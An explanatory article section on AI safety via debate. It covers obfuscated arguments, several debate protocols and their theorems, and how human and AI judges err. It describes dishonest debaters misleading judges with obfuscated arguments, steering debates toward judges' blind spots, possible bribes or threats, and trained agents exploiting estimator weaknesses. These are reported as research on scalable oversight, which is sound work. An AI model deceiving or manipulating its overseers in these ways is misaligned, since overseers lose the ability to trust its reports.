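The liar chooses X so that a factor seems equally likely to be on either side. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can only guess which, because anyone who could reliably choose the right side could factor RSA-2048. For simplicity, we can consider only the smaller of the two primes. If the honest debater guesses correctly, the liar divides the remaining range in the same way, and the debater must guess again. The chance of ten correct guesses in a row is 1 in 1,024, and the chance of twenty is about 1 in a million. Even after twenty, the range is still far too large to search. After one wrong guess, everything the liar says about the remaining range is true.

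The liar can make the same complaint about the honest debater's proof, saying that one of its steps must be wrong but the error is too hard to find.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in a real debate. The honest debater's proof is fairly short, and finding a mistake in it would be much easier than factoring RSA-2048. A judge who understood this would take the liar's failure to find a mistake as evidence that there is none, but would not expect the honest debater to find a factor. The rules could also ban arguments of this kind. Barnes and Christiano worry about subjects where the honest argument and the obfuscated one look much more alike.

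### Fragile and robust arguments

Suppose an argument for a false conclusion has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. If a judge checks 20 steps at random, the chance of finding the error is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. To have a 90% chance, the judge would have to check 900 steps.

Repeatedly halving the argument is no better than picking a step at random if the honest debater has to guess which half contains the error. In the prime-counting game described earlier, Bob always knew which half contained the false count. That knowledge lets a debater find one bad step among 1,000 in ten halvings, whereas guessing would find it in only about one debate in 1,000.

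Some arguments can have a few wrong steps and still reach a true conclusion. Suppose a conclusion can be false only if at least 10% of the steps are wrong. If 10% are wrong, 20 random checks would find an error about 88% of the time. The table also shows how much a judge learns when all 20 checks find no errors. This assumes that the judge starts with even odds that the conclusion is true, and that an argument for a true conclusion has no errors.

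| If the conclusion is false | Chance that 20 checks find an error | Chance that the conclusion is true if they find none |
|---|---|---|
| One step in 1,000 is wrong | 2% | 50.5% |
| One step in 10 is wrong | 88% | 89% |

An argument is fragile if a single error can make it fail, and robust if it takes many errors. A mathematical proof is usually fragile, because every step has to hold. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a robust argument, the claim that most published studies find a drug effective. If 200 of 300 studies support the drug, at least 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong for the drug to lose its majority. If that many were wrong, a judge who checked 20 of the 200 at random would find at least one bad study more than 99% of the time.

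Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is robust or short enough to check. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

### Why honest debaters suffer too

A judge could refuse to believe any long, fragile argument. This would stop obfuscated arguments from winning, but it would also reject many sound arguments. An honest debater may have a sound argument with 1,000 steps, and the liar can reply that it must contain an error somewhere. Checking some of the steps is unlikely to settle the dispute, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is correct too.

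The honest arguments in the physics debates were already long. Barnes and Christiano published parts of two of them, and describe each as having about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Even 99% may not be enough, because if 30 claims each have an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 74%, and with 60 claims it is 55%.

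Barnes returned to this point in a 2025 comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). She said the difficulty was telling obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones, so that the judge could still accept the honest ones. She had never doubted that a judge who ignored every argument that might be obfuscated could avoid being fooled.

### From unlimited debaters to real ones

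The PSPACE theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always know where an error was. Under the same assumption, adding cross-examination extends debate to a larger class of problems, NEXP. This raised the hope that debate could settle any question whose answer has an argument that people can follow one step at a time, even if the whole argument is exponentially long. Nobody expected real debaters to have unlimited power, but Barnes and Christiano had hoped that an AI system could use its own concepts to find the part of an enormous argument that mattered and show the judge only that part.

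They came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, they argue, we can trust only conclusions in the class MA. For problems in MA, a prover writes out a complete proof and a checker that can use random numbers verifies it in polynomial time. But if the debaters can write out the whole argument, a complicated debate is unnecessary, because a model trained to imitate a human checker could read every step. This would still help with arguments too long for a person, but not with arguments too long for the AI system itself.

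*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) calculates how much efficiency debate loses when neither debater can find the error. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps that people can't judge, and each of these expands into 1,000 steps that they can. Writing everything out takes a million steps. If the honest debater can identify the false step, only that one needs expanding, so the debate takes about 2,000 steps. If neither debater knows which step is false, the honest one may have to check all million, in which case debate saves no work.

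The problem arises because experts often know things for reasons they cannot easily write down. Barnes and Christiano note that an expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to produce, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check. The expert may trust a concept because it has worked many times before, and a language model may similarly rely on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training. Barnes told Filan that the model could in theory defend the rule by stating how well it did on each half of the training data and inviting its opponent to challenge either figure. In practice, neither debater would remember the results in enough detail.

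### Could a judge recognise an obfuscated argument?

Barnes and Christiano considered two features that might distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones, but honest arguments can have both. First, an obfuscated argument is not the reasoning that led its author to an opinion. An honest expert who reached an answer by intuition and shortcuts also has to construct a different, longer argument for a layperson. Second, obfuscated arguments are long and complicated, and every step matters. The physics debates showed that this can be true of honest arguments too.

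A reader of their post suggested another solution, in which the debate could turn to whether an argument is obfuscated if the honest debater finds it suspicious. But the judge would be hard to convince. Barnes told Filan that she might find an argument in mechanics fishy because arguments about energy are usually simpler than arguments about forces. She did not know quantum physics, so she would have no idea what a reasonable argument in that field looked like. A judge is in the same position on most questions that need a debate, and the honest debater would struggle to prove that an argument "feels wrong to someone who has solved a lot of these problems".

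The honest debater might also win by offering a simpler argument. In the debate about the pipes, a judge might well have found the point about perpetual motion more convincing than the one about Bernoulli's principle. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on this, because the judge would have to weigh two whole arguments against each other. They expected that to work less well on unfamiliar subjects than having the judge decide one very small claim.

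A different objection is that obfuscated arguments may be hard to produce. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* noted that the chance of error has to be spread thinly over many steps, which is easy with prime factors but may be hard on many other subjects. The reply was that weak versions of such arguments are probably common. Someone who has spent a limited time searching for the best answer often knows that more work would turn up a better one. In most such cases, an opponent with more resources can expose the problem. Factoring is unusual because a search makes almost no visible progress until it finds a factor.

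### How strong the evidence is

Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. They published examples about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and said there seemed to be no easy way to find the flaws without looking at every step. A reader who asked whether they had tested this by showing the arguments to other experts was told that they had not done so systematically. Barnes also told Filan that they had not "robustly experimentally shown" that liars could construct such arguments. They had written some, looked them over and judged that someone with practice could become good at writing them.

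Brown-Cohen and colleagues go further. They say that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work and take that as a sign that debates in some settings are likely to drift towards it. The debate about the pipes partly supports them, since Barnes was trying to win as the liar, not to demonstrate a theory. However, it was a single case in which one person argued both sides. Writing long arguments of this kind may not come naturally to people, so they may also be a poor guide to what AI systems can do.

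In her 2025 comment, Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters were partly to blame because they had used the wrong tactics, and that they could have built sturdier arguments from several independent lines of evidence. If most true answers have a short, robust argument, obfuscation would seldom matter. She thought counterexamples were easy to find but might be rare. For example, a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation may translate a sentence correctly but have no short way to prove the translation right.

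Shah (2021), in *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, was also unsure whether the problem would arise in practice. Later experiments have done little to settle the question. Irving, replying to Barnes in 2025, said that scalable oversight experiments since her post had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. Researchers have designed new debate rules to deal with such arguments.

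## Debate rules designed so that the honest side can win at reasonable cost

An honest debater who has to check a million steps to find one error will lose in practice, even if the rules allow a win in principle. The PSPACE theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't account for this work. Theorists have since looked for rules that let an honest debater win with a feasible amount of work, even against a liar who can compute far more.

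### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts with tasks that an AI system can carry out by following written instructions, some of which call for human judgement. In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws (a matter of judgement), keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse what remains.

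The debate then takes three steps.

1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down everything she does. When a step calls for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say.
2. Bob either accepts the result or names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else. Bob wins if it is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right.

An honest Alice only has to do the task, and an honest Bob only has to go through it again and stop at the first step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. If Alice's final answer is wrong, there must be such a step. A liar with a thousand times more computing power gains nothing, because more computing can't make a wrong step correct, and the instructions prevent the liar from hiding the error in a longer argument.

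If the task takes T steps, the honest debater's work is at most proportional to T log T, and the number of questions put to people doesn't grow with T. "Doubly efficient" refers to these limits on the honest debater and the judge. The rules rely on cross-examining separate copies of the debaters.

### Judgements that vary from person to person

People disagree about which flaws are clear, so in the full version Alice predicts a probability. Suppose she leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. A random draw with that probability settles the step. To stop either side from rigging the draw, each debater picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they keep only the fractional part of the sum. If Bob thinks 75% is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge puts the question to a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw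 is close enough to 75%.

This gives a liar a new way to cheat, by misstating every probability by too little for a sample to detect. Suppose a conclusion needs 1,000 judgements to all come out "yes", and each is certain to. Lowering each probability to 99.9% cuts the chance that they all do from 100% to 37%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit how sensitive the task can be. Let M be the task, x its input, O the actual pattern of human answers and O′ any other pattern. The task is K-Lipschitz if, for every input x,

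|P[M<sup>O</sup>(x) = 1] − P[M<sup>O′</sup>(x) = 1]| < K · (largest difference between O and O′ on any question).

If the probability of each human answer changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final result changes by less than K times that amount. When all 1,000 judgements must be "yes", K is about 1,000. If only most of them must be "yes", and people say "yes" 70% of the time, that rate has to fall by about 20 percentage points before the result changes, so K is below 5.

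The main theorem covers any K-Lipschitz task that takes T steps and asks people questions of length l. It guarantees a debate with these costs, where O(·) means "at most a constant multiple of":

| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Honest debater's computation | O(K<sup>2</sup> T log T) |
| Judge's computation | O(K<sup>2</sup> + l log T) |
| Human judgements | O(K<sup>2</sup>) |

The honest side wins at least three times in five, no matter how much computing power its opponent has. Repeating the debate makes the result more reliable, and the majority verdict of 101 debates would be right about 98% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a slightly different version of the proof in Lean.

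A constant number of judgements can still be large. In the published rules, the judge's sample for a single disputed step is about 20 million answers when K is 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose the constants to make the proof work, so a practical version could presumably use far fewer answers, but the number would still grow with the square of K. The theorem saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T. It saves none in the example where all 1,000 judgements must be "yes", because K<sup>2</sup> is then about a million.

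### Reading 23 bits of a debate

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the question and the debate a judge must read. In the method, Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob names one result that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, that result and the operation's two inputs. Naming one operation out of a million takes about 20 bits, so the judge reads about 23 bits in total. For s operations, the total is log<sub>2</sub> s + 3.

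They prove that this works for essentially everything debate can settle. If the question is n bits long, the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits for any problem in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class than PSPACE. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log<sub>2</sub> n bits under any rules, and letting the judge read bits at random hardly helps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit question takes only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but that is closer to the minimum than to a typical figure. Their method takes 43 queries if the computation has n<sup>2</sup> operations, where n is the question's length in bits, and 63 if it has n<sup>3</sup>. Each query also covers only a single bit, which is much less than a judgement about whether a study is flawed.

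The more serious limitation is that the debaters again have unlimited computing power. The judge can settle a dispute by reading 23 bits only if Bob points to the right ones, and with unlimited computing power he always knows which operation to name. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the count stays this low for debaters with ordinary limits.

### When the full argument is too long to write

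Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that some of an AI system's reasoning can't be broken into such steps. Human judgement and the AI system's reasoning are both computations, so translating the system's reasoning into steps a person could judge should make it longer by at most a polynomial factor. But that factor could still make the argument too long to write, for example when the AI system relies on a rule of thumb learned from its entire training data.

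Expanding only the disputed steps would bring back the problem of obfuscated arguments, because Bob has to know which steps to dispute. One idea was to let Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could multiply two large primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice which range contains a factor. Bob knows the answer, so he can expose a copy that pretends to know it.

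For this to work, Bob has to invent questions that Alice can't distinguish from the real ones, which is infeasible for some problems. A commenter also pointed out that the copy could just say it didn't know. The reply was that such an answer should count against Alice if the two problems are equally hard, but that nobody knew how to state that condition usefully.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

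In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, and Bob no longer has to say where the error is.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that her answer is right.
2. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
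5. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 until the judge can decide the claim directly.

Alice can earn points in three ways. She earns a few at the start if Bob's first probability favours her answer. At each level, she earns more if Bob's probabilities for the subclaims don't fit his earlier probability for the claim and she correctly named the direction of his error. At the end, the judge's decision replaces Bob's probabilities in the same comparison. Alice loses points when she names the wrong direction, and Bob's score is always the negative of hers. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ at each level.

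Suppose ρ is 3 and Alice splits her claim only once. The stakes are 1 point at the start, 3 for consistency and 9 for the judge's decision. Six of nine trials show that a drug works, so Alice is right to claim that most do. An honest Bob gives her claim 100%, and she earns 1 point.

Suppose Bob lies and gives the claim 0%, so Alice earns nothing at first. If he then rates the nine trials honestly, his ratings imply that her claim is true, and she collects 3 points for the inconsistency. To stay consistent, he has to deny that at least two of the six favourable trials support the drug. He can spread this doubt evenly by rating each of the six at 67%. Alice picks one and says that 67% is too low, the judge finds that the trial supports the drug, and she earns 9 × 1/3 = 3 points. Either way, lying leaves Bob 2 points worse off.

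Now suppose that Alice lies. She defends a false claim with a ten-step argument in which every step must be right. One step is wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob knows that the claim is false, as a debater would after running the standard test on RSA-2048, so he gives it a 0% chance of being true. He says that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one, which gives every step a 90% chance of being right. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice earns nothing from them.

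She then picks a step and says that 90% is too low. The step is right nine times in ten, which gains her 0.9 points, and wrong one time in ten, which loses her 8.1. Her average gain is zero, as it would be if she said "too high", so Bob has beaten the obfuscated argument without finding the flaw.

| Alice's claim | What Bob does | Alice's average score |
|---|---|---|
| True, six of nine trials | Rates everything honestly | 1 |
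| True, six of nine trials | Denies the claim, then rates the trials honestly | 3 |
| True, six of nine trials | Denies the claim and doubts the trials | 3 |
| False, one unknown error in ten steps | Gives each step 90% | 0 |

The general theorem has the same pattern. Let d be the number of levels, and measure scores so that the final stake is 1. An honest Alice with a suitable argument can expect at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, whatever Bob does. For any strategy that Alice might adopt, there is a Bob who keeps her average score to at most

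P(Alice's answer is right) / ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η,

where Bob can make η smaller by computing more. Alice therefore does best by being right as often as she can. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so she could still get away with a lie on some of them.

### The stability assumption

An honest Alice can rely on that score only if her argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim is changed from its true value with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε, no matter how the changes are correlated.

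For six favourable trials out of nine, ρ is 3. For many trials, two-thirds of them favourable, it is about 4. If every step of an argument must be right, ρ equals the number of steps. Suppose Alice has a sound proof with 1,000 steps, and Bob says one of them is wrong but doesn't know which. He gives each step a 99.9% probability of being correct. Alice picks one, the judge confirms it, and she earns 9 × 0.001 = 0.009 points, hardly more than the zero that a liar earns.

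The rules therefore reject sound proofs along with obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety. The estimator can beat a dishonest argument whether or not the argument is stable, so instability makes debate less useful but doesn't let the liar win. They also argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. Mathematical claims might go to a proof checker instead, leaving debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

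Many important questions may fit neither category. The work on doubly-efficient debate began with legal contracts, where one misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who gained enormous power through a few phrases in laws he drafted. The claim that a long law contains no such phrase is false if even one passage is harmful, just as a proof fails if one step is wrong, but no proof checker can test the claim.

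Brown-Cohen and Irving said in 2025 that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. But it is hard to know whether evidence is independent. Ten studies that reuse one faulty dataset look like ten pieces of evidence but may all be wrong together. Questions to the judge cannot verify independence. The researchers had listed this as an open problem, and *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, takes it up.

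The first version of the main theorem also contained an error. It defined stability using the conditional probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones. Three new co-authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

### Catching lies with random checks

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published simpler rules for the same stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob calculates ρ, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, and Alice loses at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and they repeat the process on that subclaim until the judge can check a single answer.

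Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim. If fewer than half actually do, at least 17 of the 66 don't, so Bob has more than a one in four chance of finding one of these by checking a paper at random. If she says that 50 of the 99 support it, a single paper that doesn't is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of picking it could be as low as 1 in 50. The limit on ρ lets him reject an argument like the second one without finding that paper.

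Over d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates give a 99% chance of catching the lie. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking every branch would take about 9.5 billion judgements. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

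Li and colleagues also prove that no rules can do much better if the judge is a black box, which the debaters can question but not look inside. In the same example, being right 99% of the time takes at least about 1,000 human judgements. The judge who reads 23 bits needs so few because an all-powerful Bob always knows where the error is, while a Bob who doesn't know needs repeated checks to compensate.

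An opponent may not be necessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, at least one of which is truthful. They show that a single AI system can prove its answer to a judge if changing a small fraction ε of the human answers would not change the result. The version of their method that needs the fewest human judgements guards only against a liar with limited computing power, and the number of judgements is proportional to 1/ε. Their method needs the whole computation to be specified in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice break up the problem as she goes.

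In 2018, Irving and colleagues hoped that the honest debater would see the lie and show it to the judge. In Li and colleagues' version, Bob only needs to know the structure of Alice's argument, not whether any of her answers is true. Random checks catch her because the rules forbid either side from using arguments in which one hidden error can decide the result. This restriction makes it practical to refute a lie, although in general refuting one is still no easier than telling one.

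### Barnes's reply

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She called the title of the full paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading". Irving agreed with her comment. The 2026 revision has the same title.

Jacob Pfau, who also works on scalable oversight, asked why it shouldn't change people's minds. He thought most people who knew about obfuscated arguments would have reason to update if the only remaining problem was that some honest arguments fail. Barnes had always seen the problem that way, and replied that the protocol didn't solve the examples in her original post with Christiano. These rules would probably also reject the honest arguments in their physics debates.

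Barnes would prefer rules that let the judge accept a long, fragile argument if the debaters would know where any flaw was. Under such rules, the judge could accept the proof that a primality test works, because a mathematician can quickly recognise a false step in it, but not the liar's argument about RSA-2048. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol cannot distinguish true from false arguments when both are unstable.

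Barnes's objection about usefulness seems right. The theorem removes the liar's advantage in the idealised game, but it doesn't show how often an honest debater will have a stable argument. The examples that first exposed the problem are not encouraging.

That is partly a question for experiments, and Barnes and Irving largely agreed on how to design them. Barnes wanted well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a high standard of success, such as reaching the right answer "with very high reliability". She argued that researchers who aim only for a statistically significant improvement over a comparison condition need many debates, which forces them to make each one cheap and shallow. By her standard, the experiments in which debate beat consultancy would mostly count as failures, since judges were still wrong after 12% to 42% of debates.

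Irving wanted datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments. Pfau suggested asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the steps wouldn't reveal which one the textbook uses. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and it isn't clear what independent evidence they could give.

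### From idealised machines to trained models

All these guarantees apply to idealised machines, and prover-estimator debate also needs Bob to know whatever Alice knows. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the ten-step example, she could pick the false step, say that 90% is too high and earn 8.1 points, eight times what she would earn for an honest answer. Irving replied that the two debaters are meant to be the same or similar models, and that Bob could also see Alice's thoughts or the text she was working from. He accepted that the result fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model.

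The theorems also treat human judgement as a fixed source of answers that the debaters can consult freely. In practice, the debaters would have to predict those answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can do this. Doubly-efficient debate tolerates random disagreement between people, but none of these results shows what happens when people are wrong in a consistent direction.

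Training would also have to find the honest strategies. The proof for prover-estimator debate shows that a good enough Bob exists, but nobody can run the procedure that constructs him because it requires the true answers at every step. The proof's upper bound on Bob's size also includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, though a real estimator might be much smaller. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

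Early evidence on training is discouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found that agents trained in prover-estimator games exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no information. Li and colleagues expect their own rules to be easier to train with, because honesty is the best strategy against any opponent and Bob's strategy is an explicit calculation. Alice would still have to learn to find stable arguments, and the rules can't help her when none exist.

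## Judges who err in predictable ways, and true statements that mislead

Under the debate rules described so far, the judge's answers count as correct, apart from random disagreement between people. In 2018, Irving and colleagues listed the judge first among their reasons to worry about debate. They asked whether any argument from Bob could change the judge's mind if Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes.

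Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true rather than by whether its reasoning is valid. "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" can sound valid because roses are flowers, but the reasoning fails, since dogs also need water and are not flowers.

Debate can make this worse because it follows a single line of argument. Suppose the judge thinks heavy objects fall faster than light ones even in a vacuum, and Bob's refutation relies on the fact that they don't. Alice and Bob both know this, so the debate never examines it. The judge may then reject a sound refutation because of a point nobody discussed.

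Irving and colleagues replied, by analogy with the PSPACE theorem, that once judges are good enough, only the debaters' abilities should limit debate. They did not know whether people are good enough. The remedies they suggested if people fall short were taking a majority vote, giving better judges more weight, changing the instructions, training the judges, or leaving out questions that people judge badly. Some psychological evidence supported these ideas. Tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted who was prone to belief bias, and people scored higher on science tests when the instructions focused on knowledge rather than belief.

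They also expected skilled debaters to learn to influence the judge's bias, which helps only if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify. If firm beliefs make people harder to correct, debate should help unsure judges most. In Carro and colleagues' study of human judges, unsure judges gained about 4 percentage points more than confident ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

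### Errors that a vote removes and errors that it keeps

Suppose 60% of people would judge one question correctly, but only 40% would judge another correctly because of a common misconception. The table shows how often a majority of independent judges would be right about each question.

| People who would be right alone | One judge | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
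| 60% | 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

Correct judges usually outnumber mistaken ones on the first question. On the second, most judges make the same mistake, so adding more judges to the vote makes the wrong verdict almost certain.

If four in five questions are of the first kind, replacing one judge with a vote among 101 raises overall accuracy from 56% to 79%. An overseer who looked only at the average would think the vote had worked, even though it now gives the wrong answer to nearly every question of the second kind.

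Training on people's answers has a similar effect. Irving and colleagues noted that a model trained this way can improve on those answers only by removing unsystematic errors. It learns what people usually say, including their usual mistakes.

The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists sources of systematic error, including prior beliefs, limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. People who supervise a capable AI system are especially likely to start with the belief that it is usually right.

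### People who expect the AI to be right

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied people who consulted an AI that was usually right. It first reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. This result looked like evidence that people can supervise a model by questioning it.

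On the exam-style factual questions, however, longer conversations were associated with worse answers. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and believed the model on the rest.

That strategy can produce good results without any supervision. If a model is right on 70% of questions, and a person knows 30% of the answers regardless of which ones the model gets right, the pair will be right 79% of the time. On harder questions, where the person knows only 2% of the answers, the pair will be right 70.6% of the time, barely above the model's 70%.

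The reanalysis does not prove that people did this, because hard questions could cause both long conversations and wrong answers. But the pattern did not appear in a second set of questions, whose answers people could rarely have known themselves because the stories were too long to read in the time allowed.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 192 people answered questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants could chat with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who consulted it did significantly worse, at 69%. Another group also read an argument by the model for each answer, in effect a debate with one turn per side. They were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

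The main experiment gave people more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions in the same subjects over several weeks. Participants went through four steps for each question.

1. They said how likely each answer was.
2. They read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were correct most of the time but not always.
3. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI.
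4. They gave their final probabilities.

Half of the participants also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. They chose the right answer 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. GPT-4 itself was right on 75% of the questions, so neither group did better than someone who always chose GPT-4's answer.

Online research increased participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI was correct. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

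People can reasonably become slightly more confident in an answer when a search finds nothing wrong with it. But some searches should expose the error in a wrong answer, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall. Suppose people are 75% sure of each answer, and research exposes one wrong answer in five. Their confidence drops to zero for that answer and can reasonably rise to 79% for the other four. The average is then about 63%. In the experiment the average rose, so participants seem to have given too much weight to searches that were unlikely to find the error.

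This fits confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. However, every participant saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from seeing it. There were also only 12 wrong answers, and the available sources may have happened to be misleading on those questions.

Recchia and colleagues did not test longer debates or expert judges, and they say we can learn little about scalable oversight in general from their results. Still, a judge in a debate may have the same bias without consulting an AI first. If the debate is about whether a powerful model is trustworthy, the judge can guess what the model would say and may be inclined to believe it. Recchia and colleagues recommend testing oversight methods on judges who know or can guess the model's answer. They knew of no published test in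 which human judges did better with an oversight method than by consulting a frontier model that argued for its own answer.

### Steering a debate towards the judge's blind spots

Unlike exam questions, debaters can adapt to the judge. Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. This is one form of judge hacking, which means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its errors rather than by being right.

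Even a very accurate judge could be vulnerable. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of the small claims on which debates end, and a liar can choose among 100 such claims. If the judge's errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them. The honest debater would then have to keep the debate from ending on that claim.

Kovařík and Carey compared this to finding a bug in the judge. They added that debaters might also use bribes or threats, which need not be real as long as the judge believes in them.

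A judge can also go wrong after hearing a correct refutation. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates in which their strongest AI judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had reached the wrong verdict. Twelve of these were logical reasoning problems, and the judge made a logical error in 11 of them. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to act on it.

Voudouris proposes using a jury, which helps if its members make different mistakes. The table shows how often a majority of three jurors would be wrong if each juror were wrong on 30% of questions.

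| How the jurors' errors overlap | Questions the majority gets wrong |
|---|---|
| All three are wrong on the same questions | 30% |
| Their errors are independent | 22% |
| No two are ever wrong on the same question | 0% |

When most jurors share a bias, a vote can make the result worse, as in the example with 101 judges. A jury with independent errors is also less safe in a debate than the 22% suggests, because a liar can look for questions that two or more jurors get wrong.

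Carro and colleagues' finding that discussion helped only panels made up of different AI models fits this idea, but they caution that their debaters argued for assigned statements. Their results therefore show how juries perform on average, and are weaker evidence about debaters who can choose the claims a jury is most likely to get wrong. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 paper on judge hacking by Voudouris, Witte and Akata argues that this worst case is crucial.

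### Rules for a judge whose errors nobody can locate

Debate saves work by following only one branch of an argument, but Irving has pointed out that if people are systematically biased, even examining every branch may give a bad answer. He was particularly concerned about using AI systems for safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

He thought that debate rules might still tolerate some kinds of systematic error, and in 2025 he proposed one such rule. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may select up to a fraction ε of all questions, and if the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

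If both debaters have unlimited computing power, then at equilibrium Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that still holds when any ε-fraction of the answers are wrong. For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can reverse people's answers to 100 of them. If Alice's only argument requires 20 judgements to all favour her, Bob wins by reversing one. If it requires a majority of 500 judgements and 400 favour her, she still wins with 300 after Bob reverses 100.

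The rule deals with people's unknown errors by letting Bob introduce the most damaging errors the limit allows. An argument that survives these errors will also survive the ones people actually make, if those are within the limit. The drawback is that Alice also loses when her only sound argument is fragile, much as in prover-estimator debate.

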